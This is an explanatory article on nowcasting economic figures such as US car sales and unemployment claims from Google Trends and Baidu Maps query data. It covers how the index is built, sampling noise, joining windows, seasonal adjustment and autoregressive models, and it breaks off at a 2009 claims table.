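# Nowcasting economic activity from search and map query volumes

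## What a nowcast is and why query volumes might supply one

Nowcasting means estimating a statistic for the current period, or for one that has just ended, before the official figure comes out. Governments measure sales, unemployment and output largely by surveying firms and households, and collecting the answers takes weeks or months. Central bankers and others who need the number sooner estimate it from data that arrive earlier. Counts of what people type into search engines and online maps are one such source, available within days.

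Every month the US Census Bureau asks vehicle and parts dealers what they sold, and it publishes a first total about two weeks after the month ends. Its June 2026 retail figures, for example, appeared in July (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Many people who bought cars in June had looked up models, prices and insurance on Google, and Google could count those searches before June ended. *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (Choi and Varian, 2012) uses car sales to explain the idea: car searches in the second week of June may help to estimate a June sales figure that the government releases several weeks later. Choi and Varian both worked at Google, whose public tool Google Trends shows how heavily people in a given place search for a given term.

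### The vocabulary

An estimate of June's car sales made on 20 June, say $141 billion, is a *nowcast*, while an estimate of September's sales made on the same day is a *forecast*. The *publication lag* is the time between the end of a period and the release of its figure. For dealers' sales in May 2026 it was 17 days, since the number appeared on 17 June in *Advance Retail Sales* (2026), a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

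The first official figure is usually changed later, and the change is called a *revision*. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, bases its advance estimate of retail sales on a subsample of firms and replaces it as responses from the larger survey come in. In the October 2026 release of its *Monthly Retail Trade*, growth in total retail sales from July to August was revised from 1.1% to 1.3%. A nowcast of 1.3% for August would have looked wrong in September and right in October, so anyone judging a nowcast has to know whether its target was the first figure or a later one.

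The remaining terms are used to judge estimates. The seasonally adjusted sales that FRED listed in June 2026 illustrate them. The third column holds a crude estimate, that each month's sales will equal the previous month's.

| Month (2026) | Dealers' sales, $ million | Estimate: same as last month | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 137,619 | | |
| February | 139,020 | 137,619 | 1,401 |
| March | 139,855 | 139,020 | 835 |
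| April | 138,658 | 139,855 | 1,197 |
| May | 140,261 | 138,658 | 1,603 |

An *autoregressive lag* is an earlier value of the target statistic that helps predict its current value, as April's 138,658 does for May. A *baseline model* is the model without query data that the query model has to beat; a simple one is the rule "same as last month". The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the misses, $1,259 million for this rule. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, $1,291 million. The two are close because the four misses are of similar size. If the rule had been exactly right three times and wrong by $5,036 million once, the MAE would still be $1,259 million, but the RMSE would be $2,518 million. The RMSE is therefore more useful to an analyst who fears one large mistake more than several small ones.

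Suppose the analyst refines the rule by adding the average monthly change to last month's figure. If she averages all four changes in the table, including May's, the rule misses May by about $940 million. This error measures *in-sample fit*, which is how close a model comes to the data used to estimate it. In an *out-of-sample test*, she may use only data from before the month in question. If she averages only the first three changes, the rule misses May by about $1,260 million. The first error was smaller only because May's sales had already gone into the average. The difference matters a good deal with search data. When Choi and Varian added two categories of searches to a model of US benefit claims, the in-sample fit improved a little, but the out-of-sample error over the whole period increased.

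The table also shows that there is little room for improvement in a calm period, when even a simple rule missed by less than 1% of sales on average. That is why Choi and Varian, in slides for a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, recommended first fitting the best model the existing data allow, then adding the search data, and then checking whether the out-of-sample error falls. A query series can follow a statistic closely and still add no information beyond last month's figure.

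### From searching to acting

The case for using queries starts from people's habit of looking things up before they act. Someone who needs a washing machine compares prices, someone planning a week in Hong Kong looks for hotels, and someone who has just lost a job searches for how to claim benefits. In his lecture slides *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, Varian (2022) lists searches Americans make when they lose a job, such as "michigan unemployment" and "filing unemployment". He also borrows the writer John Battelle's description of Google as a "database of intentions".

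The delay between an intention and the action varies widely. Varian thinks most searches lead quickly to an action, such as an impulse purchase, and that these searches suit nowcasting. But people may start searching for houses, new cars and holidays months before they pay, and those searches may be better for forecasting. This complicates the opening example, since some people who search for cars in June will buy in August. Choi and Varian left open whether June's queries also help predict July's sales, and expected the answer to vary between series.

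A narrower search term can be tied more closely to the event being measured. The economist Nikos Askitas, writing for IZA World of Labor, a reference site on labour economics, gives the example of "hardship letter". American homeowners who cannot make their next mortgage payment write such a letter to ask the bank for leeway, and many first search online for a sample. The search is often the first sign that a household is in trouble. Lenders' figures on late mortgages came out once a quarter with a six-week lag, while search data were available every week. The two series rose together during the recession of 2007–2009.

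People may also be franker in their searches than in other sources of evidence. Wu and Brynjolfsson point out in *How Google Searches Foreshadow Housing Prices and Sales* that searchers are not signalling strategically, as people often are when they answer surveys or bargain in a market. Askitas adds that no interviewer is present to influence them. These are good reasons to believe that searchers want the information they ask for, but they don't guarantee that searchers will act on it.

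Not everyone who searches needs to act, as long as the proportion who do stays steady. Suppose 1,000 people a day look up a certain car and 200 of them will buy it. If the number of buyers increases to 220 and the other 800 people still search, searches rise by 2% and sales by 10%, and an analyst can estimate that relation from past data. Suppose instead that a safety recall puts the car on the evening news and 100 more people look it up out of curiosity. Searches rise by 10% and sales do not rise. Constant curiosity does little harm to a nowcast, but an analyst who sees only search volumes cannot distinguish a sudden increase in curiosity from an increase in demand.

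Ambiguous words cause a similar problem. Askitas notes that a count of searches for "jobs" includes searches for Steve Jobs, and people with secure employment look at vacancies too. Some economic activity involves no searching, as when a family buys the same groceries every week or a firm reorders steel from its usual supplier. Askitas also cites an estimate that half of users produce 92% of searches, so a rise in volume need not mean that more people are searching.

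### The first studies

Epidemiologists and economists arrived at the idea separately and at about the same time. According to the review of earlier work in *Detecting Disease Outbreaks in Mass Gatherings Using Internet Data*, Wagner and colleagues suggested in 2001 that queries to a health website containing words such as "flu" might reveal an outbreak. A later study compared visits to influenza articles on another health site with official surveillance in the United States. The two were clearly correlated, but the web data gave no earlier warning, which is the main reason to use such data. Eysenbach (2009), in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, recounts that Google would not share its data, so he bought an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for influenza terms and used the advertiser's statistics to count searches. His study, published in 2006, found that searches preceded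 visits to doctors by about a week. Then Polgreen, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, found that the share of Yahoo searches about influenza rose one to three weeks before the share of laboratory cultures that were positive. They also warned that news reports or a celebrity's illness could set off searches unrelated to disease, though they expected such spikes to be short and easy to spot. Google's researchers followed with the work behind Google Flu Trends, a public service whose later errors became the field's standard cautionary example.

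Choi and Varian credit Ettredge and colleagues (2005), who studied US unemployment, with the first published paper in economics to suggest that web searches could help to forecast an official statistic. Their own first report came in April 2009. In the post announcing it, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi (2009) quoted Yogi Berra on the difficulty of predicting the future and proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present". They argued that even this would be useful if it helped to identify turning points, the dates at which a series changes direction. In their 2012 paper, a shorter and simpler version of the earlier work, they stated that they did not claim to predict the future. Many later studies took the 2012 paper as their starting point, and by Varian's count it had received 3,000 citations within about a decade.

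### Search queries, map queries and location traces

Anyone who counts search queries has to infer their purpose. Google's software sorts queries into subject categories, and Choi and Varian note that "apple" may count partly as computing, partly as food and partly as entertainment. A map query leaves less to infer, because the user is looking for a place or for directions to it. *Measuring Economic Activities of China with Mobile Big Data* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses records from Baidu Maps, the largest online map service in China. Each record held an anonymised user number, the words typed, the time and the place that the service returned. A search for a car dealership could therefore count towards the car trade without anyone interpreting the phrase.

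*Store Location Selection via Mining Search Query Logs of Baidu Maps* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that nearly 50% of queries for a place were followed by a visit, counting a visit whenever the user's phone appeared within a kilometre of the place during the next day and a half. The true proportion is probably lower, because a kilometre is a generous radius in a Chinese city and would include someone who merely lives near the shop. For Wal-Mart, the daily numbers of queries and visits had a correlation of up to 0.85 over three months. This correlation is more useful for nowcasting, which requires the two totals to rise and fall together but doesn't require knowing whether each query led to a visit.

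Map queries also tend to come shortly before the visit. Xu and colleagues found that 80% of searches for Starbucks came from within two kilometres of the café, which suggests that the searchers wanted coffee right away. Zhou, Pei and Wu (2016), in *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map*, compared hourly queries for the Bund, Shanghai's waterfront, with the number of phones that Baidu located there. On about 80% of days in 2014, the queries peaked at least an hour before the crowd did. At the Forbidden City in Beijing, the usual lead was two or three hours. Such short leads make map queries much better suited to estimating today's activity than next month's.

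The phone positions in these comparisons are a different kind of data, usually called location traces. Each trace records a user number, coordinates and a time. It contains no words or destination, so the analyst has to work out whether the phone's owner was shopping, working or changing trains. Unlike queries, traces include people who came without looking anything up. Dong and colleagues used traces to count workers in industrial parks and visitors to shopping districts, whose boundaries they had marked by hand. For a single shop or cinema they used map queries instead, because positions could not reliably separate businesses that share a building.

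Card payments record behaviour as well, and they alone of the four show how much money changed hands.

| Data | What one record holds | What it is evidence of | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | Words, time, approximate location | Interest in a subject | Curiosity counted as demand |
| Map query | Words, time, the place returned | A possible visit to that place | The user never goes |
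| Location trace | Coordinates, time | Presence | A passer-by counted as a customer |
| Card payment | Amount, time, merchant | A purchase | Cash spending left out |

Each source also has its own gaps in coverage. Dong and colleagues found fewer old people and children among Baidu's users than in the Chinese population, and a card index represents only the shops and customers in its sample. Their map-query index covered nearly three million restaurants, while the UnionPay index they compared it with drew on card payments at 100 leading restaurants. Card data can be available sooner than official figures, but they record a purchase only after it is made. A query may come earlier, perhaps an hour before a crowd gathers on the Bund or months before someone buys a house.

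## Turning query counts into a usable series

Google publishes an index of searches for a term, not the number of people who searched for it. Anyone who uses the index in a model needs to know how Google calculates it, because the calculation can make a series fall even when the number of searches has stayed the same. Two downloads of the same series on different days can also differ.

### From searches to an index

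Google starts from the *query share*:

share = searches for the term ÷ all searches in that place and period

It then rescales the shares so that the highest one in the window the user asked for becomes 100, and rounds each value to a whole number. This gives the *search index*:

index = 100 × share ÷ highest share in the window

Google explains in its help pages that without the first division, the places with the most searches would always rank highest. The drawback is that the index doesn't show how many searches a term gets. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Google Trends* that a term with 200 searches a week and a term with two million can both have an index of 100.

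Because the scale depends on the highest share in the window, old values change whenever a new peak arrives. In Varian's *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, values of 1,000 and 2,000 become 50 and 100. If the next value is 3,000, the three become 33, 67 and 100. The first value is still about half the second, but a model fitted to the old numbers now has the wrong scale. If the model had estimated $1 million of sales per index point, its estimate for the second period would drop from $100 million to $67 million without any change in searches. The analyst should therefore download the whole window again and refit the model each month, and never add the newest value to last month's file.

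Rounding does the most harm when the window contains one very large spike. If a panic sets the peak, ordinary months might score only 3 or 4. A 3 can represent any value from 2.5 to 3.5 and a 4 any value from 3.5 to 4.5, so a move from 3 to 4 means interest rose by between 0 and 80%. A window that leaves out the spike gives finer detail.

The denominator causes a slower distortion. In this invented example, people search for a term equally often every year but search more and more for other things.

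| Year | Searches for the term | All searches | Query share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.30% | 100 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 2,400,000 | 0.25% | 83 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.20% | 67 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.15% | 50 |

If total searches double, the index for a term halves even if interest in the term has not changed. When an election or a cup final sends millions of extra people to Google for a day, the index for washing machines can dip even if just as many people are looking for one.

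### Choosing what to download

A user of Google Trends can ask for a term (the words themselves), a topic or a category. Du and Hsieh (2023), in *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights*, explain that a request for *weather tomorrow* covers every search containing both words, in any order. Quotation marks fix the order, a plus sign adds an alternative and a minus sign excludes a word. To measure car buyers' interest in fuel economy, they suggest adding together "fuel efficiency", "fuel economy", "best gas mileage" and "best mpg" and excluding "motorcycle". This combined query has far more volume than "fuel efficiency" alone, which helps with several of the problems described below. Google drops queries with apostrophes, so a French analyst who wants to count searches for *offre d'emploi* (job offer) would need a phrase without one.

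Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons write in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that a topic covers more than a search term, because it also includes misspellings, acronyms, translations and related expressions. This is convenient for a country with several languages, such as Switzerland. But Google does not disclose which searches it assigns to a topic or whether the list has changed. When Hölzl and her colleagues put a topic and its own keyword into the same comparison, the topic scored lower than the keyword in some periods. This should be impossible, since the topic is supposed to include every search for the keyword.

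A category is wider still. If the user picks "Vehicle Shopping" and leaves the search box empty, Google Trends returns an index for all searches that its software assigns to that subject. Choi and Varian built their car-sales model on such categories. The user can also combine a category with a term to exclude unwanted meanings. Schwartz (*Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category*, 2026) reports that Google added the filter to its new Explore page in September 2026, and he uses it to separate the programming language Java from other meanings of the word. With categories, the analyst does not have to guess which words people search for, but Du and Hsieh warn that nobody outside Google knows how the software sorts searches or how its rules change over time. A sudden step in a category series may therefore come from a change in the software.

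Other jumps in the series have known dates. In 2011 Google improved the way it assigns searches to places, and its graphs mark improvements to its data collection on 1 January 2016 and 1 January 2022 without explaining them. An analyst can plot the series around these dates and, if the level jumps, let the model estimate separate levels for the years before and after.

Google Trends offers data for countries, states or provinces, and, in the United States, individual media markets. A state series matches a state's unemployment figures better than a national one does, but it rests on fewer searches. York, in *Using Google Trends Data for Global Research*, found that English keywords often attract more searches than local ones even where English is not the main language, so a careful translation may miss most of the searches.

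The user cannot choose the level of detail directly, since it follows from the length of the window.

| Length of window | Detail that Google Trends returns |
|---|---|
| About five years or more | Monthly |
| Nine months to five years | Weekly |
| About eight months or less | Daily |
| Three to seven days, within the past week | Hourly |

For a monthly statistic, a long window gives a monthly index without further work. Weekly data are more useful while the month is still running, but some weeks span two months. Google's weeks start on Sunday, so the week that began on 28 June 2026 had three days in June and four in July. The usual solution is to count three sevenths of that week towards June. This assumes that people search equally on all seven days, which is doubtful in a week that ends on the Fourth of July. Daily data have a similar problem. For windows of 30 days or longer, Google defines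 days by Coordinated Universal Time, so a search made in Los Angeles on Friday evening counts as Saturday.

Google returns 0 for any term with too few searches and does not publish the threshold, so a zero can mean that nobody searched or that a few hundred people did. The entry "<1" is different. It marks a period with enough searches to report but less than a hundredth of the interest at the peak. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which is mostly visible in rarely searched terms. Rijo reports Google's warning that a single spike in such a term may be an artefact. A series like 0, 0, 14, 0 is therefore nearly worthless as evidence of demand. The analyst should treat the zeros as missing values, because entering them as real lows would show demand collapsing in those months, and then try a combined query, a larger region or a longer period.

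### Sampling noise

Google calculates the index from a sample of searches so that it can answer requests quickly, and it replaces the sample from time to time. Requests for the same term, place and window on different days therefore usually return different numbers. In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech give the example of an invented term whose true index over three periods is 67, 100, 67. The sample happens to contain few searches for it, and the published index is 0, 100, 33.

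The size of the error depends on how often the term appears in the sample. If Google draws searches at random, the count for a term that makes up a small share of searches varies between samples by roughly its square root. A term that appears 200 times in each period will typically be off by about 14, or 7%, and one that appears 20 times by about 4.5, or 22%. Cebrián and Domenech simulated these two cases. The average of ten simulated downloads of the popular term had a correlation of 0.997 with the true series. The rare term had not reached that level after 20 downloads, as expected, since those contain about 400 searches for the term per period, compared with 2,000 for the popular term.

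Google does not publish the size of its sample, so nobody can work out the error for a real term in advance. Researchers have measured it by downloading the same series repeatedly, and their results differ greatly from term to term:

- D'Amuri and Marcucci, whose work Cebrián and Domenech summarise, downloaded "jobs" 24 times and found correlations of at least 0.99 between downloads.
- Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, requested the names of four Austrian cities on six days in early 2021. The later downloads had correlations of between 0.79 and 0.94 with the first.
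- Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded "GDP Growth" three times for the same ten years. The correlations ranged from 0.496 to 0.564 for Brazil and from 0.516 to 0.655 for the United States.

The spread makes sense, since many people look for jobs and very few Brazilians look up GDP growth. York's much broader study, presented at a conference in 2025, used dozens of samples for each of 6,800 queries that varied in keyword, language, period and place. The noise was greater for small populations, for places where fewer people use the internet and for earlier years. *Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020), a working paper with data for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, likewise found substantial noise for small countries and for US states. This noise is a particular problem in poorer countries,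 where official statistics are often slowest and a faster estimate would be most useful.

The remedy is to download the series several times and average the results. When Medeiros and Pires compared averages of seven downloads with averages of seven others, the correlation rose to 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. A standard formula from the theory of psychological tests, known as Spearman–Brown, gives similar figures. If two single downloads have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, two averages of k downloads should have a correlation of

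k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the average correlations that Medeiros and Pires found between single downloads, the formula predicts 0.89 for Brazil and 0.91 for the United States, slightly below what they observed. An analyst can use the formula to decide how many downloads to make. If two trial downloads have a correlation of 0.8, five are enough to reach 0.95, but if the correlation is 0.5, it takes 19.

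Noise in the search data can noticeably change a forecast. Cebrián and Domenech (2022) took a published model that predicts tourist arrivals from past arrivals and search data, and estimated it six times, changing only the day on which the search data was downloaded. The highest and lowest forecasts for the next month differed by 2,196 tourists in Innsbruck and 5,949 in Salzburg. In Salzburg and Graz, the gap could exceed 5% of the average month's arrivals.

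Noise also makes it harder to identify useful terms. Medeiros and Pires simulated 1,000 cases for each of several designs. In each case they built an artificial statistic from five of 20 economic search terms, added random noise, and tried to recover the five with LASSO, a regression method that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. With single downloads, 51% to 68% of LASSO's selections were correct, depending on the design and the country. With averages of seven downloads, 65% to 76% were correct. The gain in practice is probably smaller, because the artificial statistic in the single-download runs also came from a noisy download, whereas real unemployment or sales figures do not contain Google's sampling errors.

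Their test on real data avoids this objection. They estimated Brazil's daily cases of severe acute respiratory illness in 2020 from pandemic-related searches, using eight downloads. The RMSE ranged from 901 to 1,341 cases for the eight models that each used one download, and was 889 for the model that used their average. For deaths, the averaged model did better than the typical single download but not better than the best one (149 against 144). Averaging mainly protects against using a bad download, since nobody knows beforehand which one will be best.

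Lusher shows that a lucky sample can distort published results. He replicated 24 papers from leading economics journals, using 40 fresh samples of Google data for each result and leaving the rest of the design unchanged. The t-statistics, which measure how large an estimated effect is relative to its uncertainty, were 31% smaller on average than in the published papers, and many results lost their statistical significance. Chance alone would have raised some t-statistics and lowered others by similar amounts, so a drop this large suggests that researchers or journals tended to keep the samples that gave strong results. Hölzl and her colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that use Google Trends and found that the large majority did not check whether their data were stable across samples.

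Averaging downloads narrows the range of the series, which causes a problem for nowcasting. Every download has its maximum at 100, but noise puts that maximum in different months, so the average of many downloads never reaches 100 and the lows rise as well. In the simulation by Cebrián and Domenech, the rare term ranged from 18 to 100 in a single download and from 27 to 81 in the average of 20. If an analyst fits a model to the averaged series and then gives it one new download for the current month, the model will exaggerate the change because the new value is on a wider scale. She needs to download the whole window several times again and average those files in the same way.

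Averaging several downloads takes time, which a nowcaster has little of. Most researchers who average wait a day or more between downloads to be sure of a new sample, so files downloaded early in the week lack the last days of the month. Some force a new sample by altering the request slightly, while Du and Hsieh state that repeating the request is enough. Comparing two files is an easy check, because identical numbers mean that Google has returned the same sample. Hölzl and her colleagues found that results also differed when they requested the same data through internet addresses in the United States, Germany and Austria, so it is sensible to make every download from one place. In a dispute with the economist Simon van Norden over whether old downloads can be reproduced, Varian advised saving the data used at the time of estimation, as one should with official statistics that are later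 revised.

### Joining short windows

Daily data come only in windows of about eight months, and each window has its own scale. An analyst who needs several years of daily values has to make the windows overlap and use the shared days to put them all on one scale.

Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, describe a careful version of this method that suits any series, though they applied it to the pandemic. They divided September 2019 to December 2024 into 250-day windows that overlapped by 45 days, and discarded any file that did not contain daily values. For each overlapping day, they divided the earlier window's value by the later window's. They dropped the highest and lowest tenths of these ratios, took the median of the rest on a logarithmic scale, and multiplied the whole later window by the resulting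 ratio. They then averaged the two versions of the overlapping days and moved on to the next window. Finally, they rescaled the full series so that its highest day was 100.

The median protects the result from odd days, such as the last day of a five-day overlap on which the earlier window's sample contained unusually few searches.

| Day | Earlier window | Later window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
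| 1 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 98 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 44 | 90 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The median ratio is 0.50, so a later value of 60 becomes 30 on the earlier scale. Using the mean ratio, 0.45, would make every later value 10% too low. Days when either window has a zero cannot be used, so a rarely searched term may leave very few ratios even in a 45-day overlap.

Every join adds an error that carries into all the following windows. With 205 new days per window, the five years in this example take ten windows and nine joins. If each scale factor were 2% too high, the last window would be about 20% too high. Errors of the same size that varied in direction would partly cancel out, but would still leave a typical drift of 6%. This drift hardly matters when comparing this week's activity with last week's, but in a comparison with two years ago it could hide a recession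 or make one appear where there was none. Averaging several downloads of each window before joining them reduces the errors.

The website compares only a few terms at a time, but the same method works for longer lists. Du and Hsieh include one common term in every request. If that term is twice as popular as one term and half as popular as another, the second is four times as popular as the first. A common term of middling popularity is best, because next to a very popular one the others would shrink to a few index points and lose detail to rounding.

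In *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021) argue that joined daily series fail to capture long-run trends, however carefully one handles the overlaps. They instead download daily, weekly and monthly data for the same term and make the three agree. The monthly file covers many years on a single scale, so it supplies the long-run level, and the daily file supplies the movement within each month.

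Suppose that the joined daily series averages 60 in March, while the monthly file, on the same scale, has 50. Multiplying every day in March by 50/60 would correct the average, but if April needed a different correction, the series would jump on 1 April for no economic reason. The R function *ts_gtrends_mwd*, which came out of work by Eichenauer and colleagues, instead uses a method that the economists Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin devised for splitting quarterly figures into months. It estimates how the monthly file relates to the monthly averages of the daily series, applies that relation to each day, and spreads the remaining gap smoothly over the days so that they average to the monthly figure. Eichenauer and colleagues used it to build long daily economic indices for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which were significantly correlated with the traditional leading indicators.

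### Trends and seasons

The invented term whose index fell from 100 to 50 had one thing in common with every other term in its country. They all had the same denominator. In logarithms the relation is a subtraction:

log(share) = log(searches for the term) − log(all searches)

The last part is the same in every series, so an analyst can estimate it from many series at once. She takes logarithms of the series for a broad set of terms, smooths each one to keep only its slow movement, and averages the smooth curves. If the terms share no trend apart from the denominator's, the average traces the growth in total searches. Subtracting it from each series removes the drift. In the example, other terms with steady interest would also have fallen to 83, 67 and 50, and after the subtraction the series would be flat, as the number of searches was. The OECD's Weekly Tracker, which estimates GDP growth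 from search data, uses a version of this correction.

Whether the correction helps or does harm depends on the choice of terms. If they all concern jobs and shopping, a recession affects all of them, and subtracting the average would remove what the analyst wants to measure. This is why analysts smooth first and include terms that have little to do with the economy. The correction also cannot remove a trend specific to one sector. Cebrián and Domenech (2022) mention travellers who go straight to Skyscanner or Booking. Google searches for hotels may then decline while hotels stay full.

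A simpler alternative is to use changes from the same month a year earlier. If total searches grow by 20% a year, a term with constant searches loses 17% of its share every year. A regression's intercept can absorb this drift as long as it stays steady. Comparing with the same month also removes most of the seasonal pattern.

Query counts need *seasonal adjustment* because searches and sales often follow the calendar for separate reasons. Searches for air conditioners rise every summer, and a model that treats this rise as economic growth will predict a boom every July. Seasonal adjustment divides each value by that month's usual ratio to the yearly average. If July's index is usually twice the yearly average, an index of 99 this July becomes 49.5, which can be compared with adjusted values for other months. For their 2012 paper, Choi and Varian adjusted the search data with stl, a function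 in the statistical language R that splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.

Varian has since changed his advice and now thinks it is better to fit the model to data without seasonal adjustment, then adjust the estimate. Suppose a model using unadjusted data on searches and past sales estimates June's car sales at $146 billion. If last June's unadjusted figure was 1.04 times the adjusted one, the analyst divides by 1.04 and reports $140.4 billion, which she can compare with the adjusted figures in the news.

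There are three reasons to work in this order. The statistical office adjusts its series with its own software, and adjusting the searches with a different method leaves small mismatches that may show up in a model as a relationship. A seasonal pattern estimated from the whole sample also contains information from later years, so a test that uses it is not out of sample. Finally, some seasonal movement in searches is useful. When Easter moves from April to March, searches for hotels move with it, and a model can learn this only if the movement is still in the data. However, the model must then handle the seasons itself, for example by including the value from the same month a year earlier, and it needs several years of data to do that well.

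### The Google Trends API and other sources of counts

Much of this work is needed because the website changes its scale with every request. On 24 July 2025 Google announced an API, which lets programs request data directly and, according to Google (2025), uses one scale for all requests. The values still measure relative interest and cannot be converted into search counts, but an analyst can request only the latest month and add it to last month's file, or compare dozens of terms without a common reference term. The data come by day, week, month or year, for countries and their regions, and run up to two days before the request. A single scale does not remove sampling noise, so repeated downloads remain a sensible check.

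Few people can use the Google Trends API so far. Google planned to admit a very small first group of testers in mid-September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), who collect Google's trending searches for 125 countries in *GoogleTrendArchive*, still had no access when they wrote their paper. In August 2026 Google still described the API as an alpha version and was taking applications from testers, preferably those who already knew what they wanted to build. Rijo, writing in September, found no published price and no date for a general release. People without access use the website or unofficial software that reads it, such as the R package gtrendsR. The maintainers of pytrends, the usual choice for Python, archived it in April 2025.

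The API's main limitation for economists is that it covers only a rolling window of 1,800 days, just under five years, because Google found that most people look no further back. A request made in early December 2026 reaches back only to the end of December 2021. That gives 59 complete months, or 19 complete quarters for anyone estimating GDP. Each calendar month appears at most five times, which is little data for estimating a seasonal pattern. The window also excludes the recessions of 2008–2009 and 2020, so no one can use these data to test whether queries would have revealed either downturn early. An analyst with access can build a record longer than five years by saving the data each month, and can use the overlap method to join it to the website's monthly data, which start in 2004.

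Google also offers actual search volumes in Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers. Du and Hsieh compare it with Google Trends and find that it draws on all searches instead of a sample, so it also works for rare terms. But it covers only the last 48 months, and its figures appear two to three weeks after the month ends, about as late as the Census Bureau's first figure for car sales. It is therefore less useful for nowcasting than for checking whether a term is popular enough to give a stable Google Trends index.

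| | Google Trends website | Google Trends API | Keyword Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0 to 100, rescaled for each request | Relative interest on one scale | Number of searches |
| History | Since 2004 | Last 1,800 days | Last 48 months |
| Finest detail | Minutes, for the last few hours | Days | Months |
| Delay | Minutes | About two days | Two to three weeks |
| Access | Open | Selected testers | Advertisers |

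Outside Google's main markets, an analyst may need another source. In China, where Baidu is the leading search engine, Baidu Index reports search volumes rather than shares. A new peak therefore leaves old values unchanged, and growth in other searches does not lower a series, but growth in the number of Baidu users can raise every series. Baidu Index counts only searches that match the keyword exactly, so the analyst has to list every common variant. Naver DataLab, from the company behind South Korea's largest home-grown search engine, is closer to Google Trends. It returns an index with a maximum of 100, so its old values also shift with each new peak. Both Baidu Index and Naver DataLab can break results down by age and gender.

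## Adding queries to an autoregressive model

A cleaned search series goes into a regression as one more term, next to the statistic's own past values.

### The model without queries

For monthly car sales, Choi and Varian used this baseline in their 2012 paper:

y(t) = a + b1 × y(t−1) + b12 × y(t−12) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of sales in month t, y(t−1) is its value a month earlier, and y(t−12) is its value a year earlier. The regression fits a, b1 and b12 to minimize the sum of squared errors over past months, and e(t) is the remaining error. The first lag accounts for the recent level of sales and the twelfth accounts for the seasonal pattern.

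With US data from January 2004 to July 2011, Choi and Varian obtained a = 0.673, b1 = 0.643 and b12 = 0.296. If dealers sold $70 billion last month and $75 billion in the same month last year, the logarithms of sales in millions of dollars are 11.156 and 11.225. The equation gives 11.17, or about $71 billion. The estimate is a little above last month's figure because sales were higher a year ago.

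Logarithms turn percentage changes into differences. A rise from $10 billion to $11 billion is the same step as a rise from $100 billion to $110 billion, so a seasonal swing of 10% stays the same size in logs as the market grows. A miss of 0.06 in the log is a miss of about 6%. Converting the estimate back to dollars requires a small correction, because an upward miss of 0.5 in the log is 65% in dollars and a downward one is 39%. Without the correction, the converted estimate is slightly too low on average. Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, add half the variance of the misses to the log estimate before converting it. If the misses have a standard deviation of 8%, this raises the estimate by 0.3%, so the correction matters only for very volatile series.

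A monthly series that still contains its seasonal pattern needs lags 1 and 12, while a seasonally adjusted one can often manage with lag 1. For weekly data the yearly lag is 52, which works less well because holidays move. Thanksgiving, for example, falls 52 weeks after the previous one in most years and 53 weeks after it in others. Varian avoids the yearly lag in his later work by splitting the series into a level, a trend, 52 weekly seasonal effects and a regression on queries, and updating the first three as each new figure arrives. Daily series, such as those that analysts estimate from map queries, need the value from seven days earlier, because a shop's Saturday is more like the previous Saturday than like Friday. If the series also has a yearly pattern, a lag of 364 days matches the weekday, unlike a lag of 365.

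Leaving out a seasonal lag makes queries seem more useful than they are. People search for cars more in some months than in others, so if the baseline omits sales from the same month a year earlier, the query term will capture seasonal variation that the lag would have explained.

### The query term, and what the analyst knows on the day

The second model adds the search index for the current month, x(t):

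y(t) = a + b1 × y(t−1) + b12 × y(t−12) + c × x(t) + e(t)

Only c × x(t) contains information about month t. If c is 0.002, a ten-point increase in x(t) raises the estimate by about 2%.

The month is usually unfinished on the day of the estimate, so x(t) covers only part of it. For car sales, Choi and Varian used the first Sunday-to-Saturday week of each month, and in a December 2011 draft they put the lead over the official figure at four to six weeks. For June 2026 that week ran from 7 to 13 June. But the model also needs May's sales, which the Census Bureau did not publish until 17 June, so the full model could not have run until about four weeks before the June figure. To get an estimate on 14 June, an analyst can fit a separate regression with April's sales in place of May's.

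The analyst has to use queries from the same part of every month, past and current. A coefficient fitted to whole-month averages does not suit a single week, which is noisier and may include a holiday. In practice she keeps several regressions, one based on the first week, one on the first two weeks (as Choi and Varian did for visitors to Hong Kong), and so on, and switches to the next as more weeks of data arrive.

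Weekly statistics leave less time for a nowcast. Every Thursday the US Department of Labor publishes initial claims, the number of people who filed for unemployment benefits in the week ending the previous Saturday. Initial claims are among the earliest signs of a recession. In slides for their Federal Reserve talk, Choi and Varian show the data available just before the release of 9 July 2009. The search column gives the change since the start of the series.

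| Week (2009) | Initial claims | Searches in "Welfare & Unemployment" |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 June | 612,000 | +39% |
| 14–20 June | 630,000 | +43% |
| 21–27 June | 617,000 | +44% |
| 28 June–4 July | due on 9 July | +44% |

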